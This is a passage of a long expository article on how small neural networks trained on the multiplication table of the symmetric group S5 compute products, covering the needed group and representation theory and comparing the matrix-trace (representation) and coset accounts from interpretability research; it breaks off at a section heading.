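# Coset and representation accounts of neural networks trained on finite group composition

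## The task, the network and the group theory needed

The group composition task asks a small neural network to learn the multiplication table of a finite group from part of that table. A finite group is a finite collection of operations, such as the ways of shuffling five cards, in which doing one operation after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the collection. The task belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a trained network's weights what algorithm the network runs. It is good for practice because the correct answers are known and algebraists have studied the structure behind them for more than a century.

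Researchers who reverse-engineered networks trained on group composition have proposed different algorithms. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the networks multiply matrices and take a trace. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that the networks detect which of certain subsets, called cosets, contains the product. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then looked for a circuit that would explain both sets of observations. Judging between these accounts requires a little algebra, most of which can be illustrated with permutations of a few objects.

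### Groups of permutations

A permutation of three objects labelled 1, 2 and 3 sends each label to a label, with no two sent to the same one. For example, 213 is the permutation that sends 1 to 2, sends 2 to 1 and leaves 3 alone. The six permutations are 123, 132, 213, 231, 312 and 321.

The product of two permutations is the result of applying one after the other. Here ab means a first, then b. In 213 times 321, 1 goes to 2 and stays there, 2 goes to 1 and then to 3, and 3 stays at 3 and then goes to 1, so the product is 231. In the opposite order, the product is 312.

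These six permutations form a group: the product of any two is again one of the six, the placement of brackets in a longer product doesn't affect the result, there is an identity element e (here 123) that changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The order of multiplication can change the result, as the example shows, and this is important for the design of the network. The group of all permutations of n objects is called the symmetric group Sn. S3 has 6 elements, and S5, the main example in all three papers, has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120.

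Chughtai and colleagues justify the choice of S5 partly by Cayley's theorem, which states that every finite group is isomorphic to a subgroup of some symmetric group. In theory, understanding how permutations compose would then be enough to understand composition in any finite group. This inference is loose, because a network trained on a small group need not work like one trained on the symmetric group that contains it.

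Textbooks differ on which factor of a product acts first, and switching conventions swaps "left" and "right" in everything below. The worked products in Stander and colleagues match applying a first and then b, if one follows the labels.

### Subgroups and cosets

A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group under the same operation, so it contains the identity and all products and inverses of its elements. The running example is H₁, the set of permutations that leave 1 in place. In S3 it has two elements, 123 and 132. In S5 it has 24, because the other four labels can move freely, and it has the same structure as S4. Each label has such a subgroup, so S5 contains H₁ through H₅.

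Multiplying every element of H₁ by a fixed permutation g on the right gives the right coset H₁g, and multiplying on the left gives the left coset gH₁. With g = 213 in S3, the right coset is {213, 231}, whose members both send 1 to 2, and the left coset is {213, 312}, whose members both send 2 to 1.

In general, an element of H₁g first fixes 1 and then applies g, so it sends 1 wherever g does. Right cosets of H₁ therefore sort permutations by where they send 1. S5 has five of these cosets, one for each destination, and each contains 24 permutations. An element of gH₁ applies g and then a permutation that fixes 1, so left cosets sort permutations by which label they send to 1. The left cosets of any subgroup divide the group into non-overlapping sets of equal size, and so do the right cosets.

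Two subgroups H and K are conjugate when K = gHg⁻¹ for some element g. For permutations, conjugation relabels the objects. If τ is the swap of 1 and 5, then τH₁τ⁻¹ = H₅, because τ moves 5 to position 1, an element of H₁ leaves it there, and τ⁻¹ moves it back. When H and K are conjugate, some right coset of H is also a left coset of K. Here that shared coset is H₁τ = τH₅, the 24 permutations that send 1 to 5. The five right cosets of H₁ group permutations by where they send 1, and the five left cosets of H₅ group them by what they send to 5.

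A subgroup is normal when conjugation by any element leaves it unchanged, or equivalently when its left and right cosets are the same sets. H₁ is not normal, since conjugation by τ turns it into H₅. Any permutation can be written as a sequence of swaps of two labels. The sequences for a given permutation either all have even length, in which case the permutation is called even, or all have odd length, in which case it is called odd. The 60 even permutations of five objects form the alternating group A₅, the standard example of a normal subgroup, and the 60 odd ones form its only other coset.

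If N is normal, the cosets of a and b determine the coset of ab. For example, odd times odd is even, and odd times even is odd. This fails for H₁. If a sends 1 to 2 and b sends 1 to 3, then ab sends 1 to wherever b sends 2, which the two cosets don't determine. S₅ has 156 subgroups, but the only normal ones are A₅, the identity subgroup and S₅ itself. A network that works with cosets can therefore multiply parities directly, but it needs a less direct method for everything else.

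### Representations and characters

A representation ρ assigns to each group element g an invertible d × d matrix ρ(g) so that ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b) for all a and b. The size d is the same for every g and is the dimension of the representation.

The cyclic group Cₙ, which consists of the n rotations of a regular n-sided polygon, gives the easiest example. Its elements are the powers of a single rotation r, and the matrix for rᵏ is the familiar one for turning the plane by an angle θ:

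```
ρ(rᵏ) = [ cos θ   −sin θ ]
        [ sin θ    cos θ ]        with θ = 2πk/n
```

Multiplying two of these matrices adds their angles, and adding angles around a circle of n steps is addition modulo n. Chughtai and colleagues could therefore treat an earlier result as a special case of theirs, because the network that Nanda and others had reverse-engineered on addition modulo 113 was composing elements of C₁₁₃. The group also has faster versions of this representation, which turn the plane by two, three or more steps for every step of r. These correspond to the frequencies of ordinary Fourier analysis.

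A representation is faithful if it assigns different matrices to different elements. The double-speed representation of C₆ is not faithful, because r³ turns the plane through a full circle and so gets the same matrix as e, the identity matrix.

The character χ of a representation ρ maps each element g to the trace of ρ(g), the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. For the rotations above, χ = 2 cos θ, which is largest at θ = 0, where the matrix is the identity. More generally, for any d-dimensional real representation, χ(g) is at most d and equals d only when ρ(g) is the identity matrix. This is because some power of g is the identity, so the eigenvalues of ρ(g) are complex numbers of absolute value 1. The trace is the sum of these d eigenvalues, so it can equal d only if they are all 1. Since ρ(g) has finite order, it is diagonalizable, so it must then be the identity. When ρ is faithful,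 χ therefore has its maximum only at e.

Characters also take equal values on conjugate elements x and gxg⁻¹. Two permutations in a symmetric group are conjugate when they have the same cycle shape. For example, all single swaps are conjugate to one another, and so are all cycles through five labels. S5 has seven conjugacy classes.

An irreducible representation, or irrep, is one whose matrices preserve no subspace except the zero subspace and the whole space. Every representation of a finite group decomposes into irreps. For example, S5 has a representation by 5 × 5 permutation matrices, where the matrix for a permutation g has a 1 in row i and column j if g sends i to j, and zeros elsewhere. These matrices multiply as the permutations do. They all fix the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), because shuffling equal coordinates changes nothing. They also preserve the four-dimensional subspace of vectors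 whose coordinates sum to zero, and their action on it is the standard irrep.

The trace of a permutation matrix is the number of labels it fixes, and the removed direction contributes 1 to that trace, so the character χ(g) of the standard representation is the number of fixed labels minus 1. This gives 4 at the identity, 2 at a single swap and −1 at a five-cycle. The character also shows that the representation is irreducible, because a representation of S5 is irreducible exactly when the square of its character averages 1 over the group. Durham University's *Character theory* has a table listing the sizes of the seven classes as 1, 10, 15, 20, 20, 30 and 24, and the standard character on them as 4, 2, 0, 1, −1, 0 and −1. Multiplying each squared value by its class size and adding gives 16 + 40 + 0 + 20 + 20 + 0 + 24 = 120, so the average over the group's 120 elements is 1.

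A finite group has as many irreps over the complex numbers as conjugacy classes, so S5 has seven. Their dimensions are 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 (Groupprops, *Linear representation theory of symmetric group:S5*).

| Irrep | Dimension | Dimension squared | Character at a single swap | Partition label | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | (5) | every element goes to the number 1 |
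| sign | 1 | 1 | −1 | (1,1,1,1,1) | even elements go to 1, odd ones to −1 |
| standard | 4 | 16 | 2 | (4,1) | permutation matrices without the all-ones direction |
| sign-standard | 4 | 16 | −2 | (2,1,1,1) | standard times sign |
| 5d-1 | 5 | 25 | 1 | (3,2) | symmetric square of standard, less trivial and standard |
| 5d-0 | 5 | 25 | −1 | (2,2,1) | 5d-1 times sign |
| 6d | 6 | 36 | 0 | (3,1,1) | exterior square of standard |

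The symmetric and exterior squares in the last column are the representations on symmetric and antisymmetric 4 × 4 matrices, which have 10 and 6 free entries. Removing the irreps of dimension 1 and 4 from the symmetric square leaves a five-dimensional irrep. The papers label the irreps differently, which makes them harder to compare. Stander and colleagues use partitions (ways of writing 5 as a sum), Wu and colleagues use labels such as 5d-0, and Chughtai and colleagues call the two five-dimensional irreps 5d_a and 5d_b.

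Every irrep of S5 with dimension above 1 is faithful. The elements that an irrep ρ sends to the identity matrix form a normal subgroup, and the only normal subgroups of S5 are the trivial one, A5 and S5 itself. If the subgroup were A5 or S5, the matrices would depend at most on parity, and ρ would have dimension 1. For the five larger irreps, the subgroup therefore contains only the identity. In principle, any one of these irreps carries enough information to identify all 120 permutations, while the sign irrep carries only the parity, which is a single bit.

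### The group Fourier transform

A real-valued function on S5 is a list of 120 numbers, one for each permutation. The group Fourier transform is a change of basis that describes this list by irreps instead of entry by entry, much as the discrete Fourier transform describes a sequence by frequencies. The two transforms are the same on a cyclic group.

The new basis comes from the representation matrices. Fix an irrep of dimension d, fix one of its d² matrix positions, and read off the entry in that position as g runs through the group. The result is a function on the group. Functions that come from different irreps are orthogonal to each other, so each irrep has a block of d² dimensions to itself, and every function splits in exactly one way into a piece from each block. For S5 the blocks have to fill 120 dimensions, and they do: 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120. (The rule about squares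 is a theorem about complex matrices, and for cyclic groups, whose plane rotations split further over the complex numbers, it needs adjusting. Symmetric groups give no trouble, because all their irreps have versions with real entries.)

In symbols, the transform of a function f at the irrep ρ is a d × d matrix, and a second formula recovers f from these matrices:

```
f̂(ρ) = Σ_g f(g) ρ(g)

f(g) = (1/|G|) Σ_ρ d_ρ · tr[ f̂(ρ) ρ(g⁻¹) ]
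```

Here |G| is the number of elements in the group and d_ρ is the dimension of ρ. A function is irrep-sparse if it lies in a single block, meaning that f(g) = tr(ρ(g)A) for one irrep ρ and some fixed matrix A. A list of 120 random numbers has, on average, d_ρ²/120 of its squared length in the block for ρ, which is 30% for the 6d irrep, about 13% for the standard one and less than 1% for the sign. The embedding matrices of an untrained network have roughly these proportions, so anything close to 100% in one block results from training.

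The function that equals 1 when g sends 1 to 5 and 0 otherwise is the indicator of a coset that H₁ and H₅ share. It is also the entry in row 1, column 5 of the permutation matrix, which decomposes into the trivial and standard irreps. The trivial piece is the constant 1/5. The standard piece is 4/5 on the 24 permutations in the coset and −1/5 on the other 96. Their squared lengths are 4.8 and 19.2, which add up to 24, the squared length of the original function, so the function has no component in the other five blocks. Subtracting the average therefore turns a test for coset membership into a function in a single irrep's block. The same weights can have a simple description in terms of either cosets or irreps, which helps explain how two teams could study one kind of network and name different structures.

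### The task and the network

The input encoding does not show that the elements of S5 are permutations. Each of the 120 elements is represented by a one-hot vector, a list of 120 entries with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The input is an ordered pair of elements, and the target is their product. S5 has 120² = 14,400 such pairs. All three papers train on 40% of them, or 5,760 pairs, and random guessing on the rest would be right 1 time in 120 on average. The task does not require training on only part of the table. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses training on the complete table of an arbitrary finite group to study which internal structure emerges.

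The computation itself has few steps. One embedding matrix turns the left element into a vector, and a separate one does so for the right element, since in a group where order matters the two inputs play different parts. A linear layer combines the two vectors into 128 hidden units, or neurons. Each neuron applies a ReLU, the function that keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the 128 results into 120 logits, one score for every candidate answer, and the highest score wins. (Chughtai and colleagues trained one-layer transformers as well, but their detailed analysis concerns this simpler design.)

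Nothing nonlinear happens between the embeddings and the linear layer, so one can multiply those matrices together and forget about the vectors in between. Write x and y for the inputs and z for a candidate answer. The logit is then

```
f(z | x, y) = w_b(z) + Σ_i  u_i(z) · ReLU[ l_i(x) + r_i(y) ]
```

where i runs over the neurons. Neuron i has a left weight l_i(x) for every possible left input, a right weight r_i(y) for every right input and an output weight u_i(z) for every answer, and w_b is a bias added to the scores. The sum inside the brackets is the neuron's pre-activation. Wu and colleagues write the output bias out explicitly; the other two papers leave it out of their descriptions.

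This form is useful because l_i, r_i and u_i are all functions on the group. For S5, each is a list of 120 numbers that can be described directly in terms of cosets and Fourier blocks. The network reduces to 128 such triples and a bias, 46,200 numbers in total, and any explanation of it has to be a statement about those numbers.

Without the ReLU, the logit for z would have the form F(z, x) + G(z, y), a score for z given the left input plus a score for z given the right one. No score of this form can get the complete multiplication table right. For any element c other than the identity, the correct answer xy and the wrong answer xyc have the same total logit over all pairs of inputs. This is because, for a fixed x, both xy and xyc run through the whole group exactly once as y varies, so the F terms have the same total for both answers. The same holds for the G terms when y is fixed and x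 varies. The correct answer therefore cannot have the higher logit on every pair. An account that describes only the structure of the weights on either side of the ReLU does not yet explain how the network multiplies.

Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. trained their S5 networks for 250,000 passes over the training pairs, with strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. Wu et al. used a variant of the optimiser that needs about a tenth as many passes, and noticed no significant difference in the finished networks. For S5, Chughtai et al. surveyed the learned irreps across 50 random starting points, while Stander et al. used 128 starting points and Wu et al. used 100.

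Networks trained this way show grokking. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes this as a network fitting its training data perfectly, doing no better than chance on unseen data for thousands more steps, and then abruptly getting almost all of it right. Power and colleagues first reported the effect in 2022 on small algorithmic tasks, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) still treats the cause of the delay as an open question. In the main S5 run of Chughtai and colleagues, the network had memorised its training pairs by about epoch 2,000 (an epoch is one pass over those pairs), but its loss on unseen pairs fell only between epochs 87,000 and 120,000. The three accounts concern networks' weights after this change, when the networks answer nearly every pair in the table correctly.

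## The representation account: multiply matrices and take a trace

The representation account grew out of a study of modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 and worked out from its weights how it did so (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The network's method relied on trigonometric identities and seemed specific to addition. Chughtai and colleagues, who credit the core idea to Sam Marks, recognised it as one case of a method that works for every finite group. They called the general method group composition via representations (GCR) and looked for it in networks trained on S5 and six other groups.

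### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the 113 × 113 possible pairs. It has an attention layer, which combines the two inputs, followed by 512 ReLU neurons. Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and let ω = 2πk/113. Each number then has a place on a circle, at an angle of ω times the number, and the algorithm adds angles in three steps:

```
1.  look up     cos(ωa), sin(ωa), cos(ωb), sin(ωb)

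2.  multiply    cos(ω(a+b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)
                sin(ω(a+b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb)

3.  score c     cos(ω(a+b−c)) = cos(ω(a+b))cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a+b))sin(ωc)
```

The embedding holds the values for step 1. The attention layer and the neurons carry out step 2, and the output weights carry out step 3, where cos(ωc) and sin(ωc) are fixed numbers for each candidate answer c. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when ω(a + b − c) is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, this happens only for the correct answer.

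One frequency is therefore enough in principle, but the margin is tiny. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 at k = 35, so adding the two cosines separates it from the right one. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four other networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, used three or four frequencies each, and not the same ones.

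A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the main network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with this sum, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the other 5% was not helping the network's predictions. Most neurons also depended on a single frequency. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's output.

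### The general algorithm

GCR uses a matrix where the Fourier algorithm uses a point on a circle. Let ρ be a d-dimensional irrep of a group, a and b two inputs, and c a candidate answer.

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. Score each c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). This is the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), or in other words the character χ(abc⁻¹).

For the cyclic group of 113 elements, ρ(a) is the rotation matrix for the angle ωa, and writing out the matrices gives each step of the Fourier algorithm.

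| GCR | With 2 × 2 rotation matrices | Fourier algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| ρ(a) and ρ(b) | The entries are cos(ωa), ±sin(ωa), cos(ωb) and ±sin(ωb) | The four values in step 1 |
| ρ(a)ρ(b), first column | cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb), and below it sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb) | The two identities in step 2 |
| tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)) | 2cos(ω(a+b))cos(ωc) + 2sin(ω(a+b))sin(ωc) | Twice the score in step 3 |

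The second column of the product contains the same two expressions in reverse order, with one sign flipped. A network that adds five cosines is therefore adding the characters of five irreps.

The proof that GCR gives the right answer uses the bound from the previous section, that χ(g) is at most d, with equality only when ρ(g) is the identity matrix. If c = ab, then abc⁻¹ is the identity element, so its matrix is the identity matrix and the score is d, the maximum. Another candidate c ties with ab exactly when ρ(abc⁻¹) is also the identity matrix, which means that ρ(c) = ρ(ab). The maximum is therefore unique for every pair of inputs if and only if ρ is faithful. For example, the sign irrep of S5 is not faithful, and all 60 permutations of the correct parity tie for the highest score.

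For the standard irrep of S5, the score of c is the number of labels that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, minus 1. The correct answer scores 4. The ten permutations that differ from it by a single swap score 2, the twenty that differ by a three-cycle score 1, and the rest score 0 or −1. The ten that score 2 all have the opposite parity to the correct answer, so a network can widen the gap by adding a small multiple of the sign character, which raises the correct answer's score and lowers theirs.

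Steps 1 and 3 suit a neural network well. Step 1 is a lookup, and the trace in step 3 is a sum of entries of ρ(ab), each multiplied by a fixed entry of ρ(c⁻¹), which the output weights can store. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the inputs. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, the attention layer can do some of this multiplication, since its values and attention weights both depend on the inputs. The main S5 network has no attention layer, so its ReLU neurons must do all the multiplication.

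### Evidence from the main S5 network

Chughtai and colleagues first tested GCR on the logits alone, using all 120³ of them, one for each pair of inputs and each candidate answer. After subtracting the average logit for each pair, they correlated the logits with χ(abc⁻¹) for each irrep. The correlation was 0.767 for the standard character, 0.509 for the sign character and zero for the other four nontrivial characters. Characters of different irreps are orthogonal, so the squared correlations add, and the two characters together explain 84.8% of the variance in the logits.

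Any network that solves the task would show some correlation with characters. If a network gave the right answer one score and all 119 wrong answers the same lower score, its logits would have a correlation of d/√119 with the character of each d-dimensional irrep. That is 0.37 for the standard irrep, 0.09 for the sign and 0.55 for the six-dimensional one. The real network's correlations are much more selective, with four at zero. These zeros are stronger evidence for GCR than the size of the two nonzero values, because they show that the network builds its answer from only two irreps.

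The weights have the same two components. The standard irrep accounts for 93.0% of each input embedding and the sign irrep for 6.95%, with nothing measurable left over. Before training, the standard irrep's share would be about 13%. In the output weights, the two shares are 84.5% and 9.58%, with 5.96% outside both. The embeddings have rank 17 out of a possible 120, with 16 dimensions from the standard irrep's block and one from the sign irrep.

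Of the 128 neurons, 119 use only the standard irrep, 7 use only the sign irrep, and 2 always output zero. Wu and colleagues also found single-irrep neurons in their networks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves that if neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU, an idealised form of training on the whole table drives each neuron to a single irrep or a conjugate pair.

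Chughtai and colleagues deleted parts of the neurons' output one at a time and measured the loss to find out which parts the network depends on. A uniform guess among the 120 possible answers gives a loss of ln 120, or about 4.79.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| none | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ |
| delete the ρ(ab) directions of the standard irrep | 7.55 |
| delete the ρ(ab) directions of the sign irrep | 0.0009 |
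| delete the ρ(a) and ρ(b) directions | no change |
| replace the neurons' outputs with the entries of ρ(ab) | 7.00 × 10⁻⁷ |

The ρ(ab) directions are the parts of the neurons' output that vary with the inputs as the entries of ρ(ab) do. Removing the directions for the standard representation makes the network do worse than guessing, while removing those for the sign representation only lowers its confidence somewhat. In the last row, a network given exactly what step 2 is meant to produce performs better than the original. These results are good evidence that the output layer uses ρ(ab), but they do not establish how the neurons produce it.

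Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices ρ(ab) from the neurons, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. They first projected the neurons' outputs onto the ρ(ab) directions, which leaves only combinations of the 16 matrix entries. If the neurons contain 16 independent combinations, a change of basis then recovers the entries themselves. The result shows that all of the entries are available, but the error is so low because of the projection.

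Because researchers knew the components of the final circuit, they could track its formation during training. Nanda and colleagues had introduced two progress measures, quantities that track a mechanism's growth before the network's behaviour changes. The restricted loss measures the network's performance using only the parts of its computation that belong to the final algorithm. The excluded loss measures its performance on the training pairs without those parts, which indicates how much it relies on memory. In the S5 network, the sign irrep appeared in the logits at around epoch 250 and the standard irrep at around epoch 50,000. The restricted loss had begun to fall before epoch 87,000, when the loss on unseen pairs began to drop suddenly. The network had therefore built much of the general solution while its test results were still poor, and the drop came as weight decay removed the memorised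 answers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes grokking as the setting in which researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely.

### The multiplication step

Step 2 is the weak point of the account. If the neurons multiply ρ(a) by ρ(b), their outputs should contain ρ(ab), but the outputs of the standard neurons contain little of it.

| Neurons | ρ(a) | ρ(b) | ρ(ab) | None of these |
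|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 sign neurons | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.00% |
| 119 standard neurons | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |

The percentages are shares of the variance in the neurons' outputs. The large shares for ρ(a) and ρ(b) are less of a problem for GCR than they look. For any number u, ReLU(u) = ½u + ½|u|. A neuron's pre-activation u is a function of a plus a function of b, so the ½u part can contain ρ(a) and ρ(b) but not ρ(ab), which has to come from the ½|u| part. If u has a bell-shaped distribution, the ½u part makes up about 73% of the output's variance, which is close to the 76.7% in the table. The 12.1% is a bigger problem, because it means that something with no role in GCR makes up slightly more of the variance than ρ(ab) does.

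Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this remainder is a by-product of multiplying with a single ReLU layer, and they confirmed that deleting it does no harm. But they worked the multiplication out in full only for the sign irrep, where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. Write s for the sign of a and t for the sign of b. The seven sign neurons are of four kinds, and since s and t can only be 1 or −1, each kind has an exact formula:

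```
ReLU( s + t) = ½(1 + s + t + st)
ReLU(−s − t) = ½(1 − s − t + st)
ReLU( s − t) = ½(1 + s − t − st)
ReLU(−s + t) = ½(1 − s + t − st)
```

In the first line, for example, both sides equal 2 if s = t = 1 and 0 for the other three combinations. Adding the first two lines and subtracting the last two cancels everything except the products and leaves 2st, which is twice the sign of ab. (The paper's appendix adds all four terms, which would give a constant. The minus signs come from the output weights, which are proportional to the sign of c for the first two kinds of neuron and to its negative for the last two.) The table shows 33.3% three times because each neuron's output in these formulas consists of three terms of equal size, apart from the constant.

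The same combination of neurons does not multiply numbers in general. For arbitrary u and v, |u + v| − |u − v| has the sign of uv, but its size is twice the smaller of |u| and |v|. With u = v = ½ it gives 1, where 2uv would be ½. For larger irreps, Chughtai and colleagues point out that most of their matrices have entries of 0, 1 and −1 only, and for two such entries p and q there is another exact formula:

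```
pq = ReLU(p+q−1) + ReLU(−p−q−1) − ReLU(p−q−1) − ReLU(−p+q−1)
```

The standard neurons cannot be applying this formula entry by entry. The formula needs a constant −1 inside every ReLU, but the hidden layer has no bias term, and the embeddings contain nothing outside the sign and standard blocks that could supply a constant. There are also too few neurons. Ordinary multiplication of two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 products of entries, or 256 neurons at four per product, and the network has only 119 standard neurons. The paper mentions Strassen's algorithm as the sort of shortcut a network might find, but for 4 × 4 matrices it still takes 49 multiplications, or 196 neurons.

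Step 2 was therefore a conjecture for every irrep of dimension above 1. The evidence for it was that the neurons contained ρ(ab) and that deleting ρ(ab) hurt performance. Wu and colleagues later wrote that the account had treated the ReLU computation as a black box, and Stander and colleagues could not find matrix multiplication in any irrep except the sign irrep.

### Seven groups and two architectures

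Chughtai and colleagues studied groups partly to test the universality hypothesis in mechanistic interpretability, which holds that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. If it is true, what researchers learn from one small network should carry over to others. Group composition is a convenient test because it provides a family of related tasks and, if GCR is right, a complete list of the possible features, one for each irrep.

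They trained two architectures, the plain network used for S5 and the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, on seven groups, with four random starting points for each combination. The groups were two cyclic groups, two dihedral groups, S5, S6 and A5. A dihedral group contains the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon, so D59, for the 59-sided polygon, has 118 elements. In the plain networks, the irreps that each network used accounted for about 99% or more of the input embeddings on average and between 93% and 99% of the output weights, while the fit to the logits varied more.

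| Group | Elements | Average share of ρ(ab) in the neurons, plain network | Logit variance explained by characters, plain network | Logit variance explained by characters, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C113 | 113 | 12.0% | 93–98% | 95–98% |
| C118 | 118 | 13.3% | 97–98% | 97–99% |
| D59 | 118 | 12.4% | 49–57% | 46–68% |
| D61 | 122 | 12.5% | 50–55% | 41–59% |
| S5 | 120 | 12.1% | 39–85% | 59–73% |
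| S6 | 720 | 9.0% | 35–64% | 45–66% |
| A5 | 60 | 10.3% | 44–51% | 25–63% |

The main S5 network, at 84.8%, is at the top of its range. The other three plain S5 networks in this comparison reached 39%, 59% and 60%. The fit is close only for the cyclic groups, where the order of the inputs doesn't matter and GCR reduces to the Fourier algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had already found. For the five groups where order matters, characters typically explain about half of the variance.

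Chughtai and colleagues did not regard this as evidence against GCR. In their view, a ReLU layer can only approximate matrix multiplication, and some of its by-products reach the logits because they overlap with the ρ(ab) directions. They suspected that extra orthogonality properties of the discrete Fourier transform prevent this overlap in cyclic groups. The losses partly support their view. In the plain S5 networks, keeping only the ρ(ab) terms of the relevant irreps lowered the average loss from 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, so the unexplained half of the logits did not improve performance. But in the plain C113 networks, where characters explain nearly all of the variance, the same restriction raised the average loss from 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.9 × 10⁻³, so the small part that GCR leaves out evidently helped there. Removing the ρ(ab) terms instead pushed the average loss above chance for every group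 and both architectures.

Some of the transformers also illustrate the result about faithful irreps. One network trained on S6 used only one five-dimensional irrep, and its test loss was about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Another, trained on A5, used only the standard irrep.

### Which irreps the networks choose

Even with the same group, architecture and training data, the networks learned different irreps. Over 50 random starting points on S5, the sign and standard irreps appeared most often. The sign-standard irrep and the two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, at roughly equal rates, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Most networks used two irreps, typically the sign and the standard, but some used more. The number of irreps also depended on the architecture. On C113, the plain networks used between 10 and 15 frequencies, while the transformers used only three or four despite having more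 parameters.

Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer simple irreps, meaning low-dimensional ones. An S5 network would then use irreps of dimension at most 4, since the smallest faithful irreps have dimension 4, and would choose between the standard and sign-standard irreps more or less at random. Instead, networks often learned five-dimensional irreps and clearly preferred the standard irrep to the sign-standard one.

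This preference is odd, because the sign-standard irrep performs better for the same total size of weights. Its character is the standard character multiplied by the sign, so the ten permutations that differ from the correct answer by a single swap score −2 instead of 2. The highest score for a wrong answer is then 1, so the margin is 3, compared with 2 for the standard irrep. Wu and colleagues later traced the preference to the number of neurons each irrep requires.

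Dimension has some influence on the order in which networks learn irreps. They consistently learned the sign irrep first, and small networks learned it even when they never generalised. Some of the small networks that did generalise dropped it late in training and used the capacity for a larger irrep. Among the other irreps, the order did not strictly follow dimension. Changing the width of the hidden layer between 32 and 256 neurons did not noticeably affect which irreps the networks learned.

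Chughtai and colleagues distinguished two forms of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, common principles govern what networks learn, but the features and circuits each network uses to implement them are somewhat arbitrary. They considered their results compelling evidence for the weak form and against the strong one. The main S5 network, for example, contains only two of the six possible circuits, so someone who studied only that network would have missed the other four. They recommended checking an explanation on many networks, and hoped that researchers might eventually compile something like a periodic table of the features that networks can learn for a given task.

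The case against strong universality is solid, because it requires only that different networks use different irreps, and they do. The case for weak universality depends on which principle the networks are said to share. Measurements across groups show that the networks organise their weights by irrep and that their outputs depend on ρ(ab). The claim that they all run GCR also requires step 2, which the measurements do not test.

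GCR did not account for one of the paper's own observations. Chughtai and colleagues plotted the embeddings of the 120 elements of S5 with t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional vectors to points on a plane so that similar vectors tend to be close together. The points formed clusters that were the cosets of a 12-element subgroup. Other runs produced clusters from other subgroups. Because t-SNE itself involves randomness, they found it hard to tell whether the pattern was meaningful.

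## The coset account: detect which coset contains the product

The coset clusters that Chughtai and colleagues saw in their plots of the S5 embeddings also appear in individual neurons, where no plotting method could have created them. Stander and colleagues trained networks with the same design on S5 and S6 and examined each neuron's left and right weights as functions on the group. For almost every neuron, these functions took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. They concluded that the networks use a mechanism they called a coset circuit, in which each neuron detects whether the product of the two inputs lies in one particular coset and the output layer combines many of these results into an answer.

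### Sign neurons

The simplest case uses the two cosets of A5, the even and the odd permutations. The signs of the left and right inputs are s and t, 1 for even and −1 for odd. A typical sign neuron has left weight s and right weight −t, so its pre-activation is s − t.

| Left input | Right input | Product | Pre-activation | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | even | 0 | 0 |
| odd | odd | even | 0 | 0 |
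| even | odd | odd | 2 | 2 |
| odd | even | odd | −2 | 0 |

(The paper's text swaps the last two rows, but its diagram of the neuron has them right.)

A neuron fires when its output after the ReLU is positive. If this neuron fires, the product is odd, but if it does not fire, the product may be even or odd, because the ReLU turns the −2 in the last row into a zero. A second neuron with pre-activation t − s fires only for the odd products that the first one misses. The two outputs sum to |s − t|, which is 0 for every even product and 2 for every odd one.

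Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two sign neurons. Wu and colleagues showed that two are enough if the output bias helps. Since |s − t| = 1 − st, a candidate answer c with sign sgn(c) can get the score

```
sgn(c) − sgn(c)·|s − t|  =  sgn(c)·st
```

This is 1 if c has the same parity as the product and −1 if it doesn't. The first term on the left is the bias. Without it, the two neurons would favour odd answers after an odd product but would have no effect after an even one. The four kinds of sign neuron in the main network of Chughtai and colleagues produce the same result without a bias.

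To separate the 60 candidates of the right parity, the network needs subgroups that are not normal.

### A neuron built on H₁ and H₅

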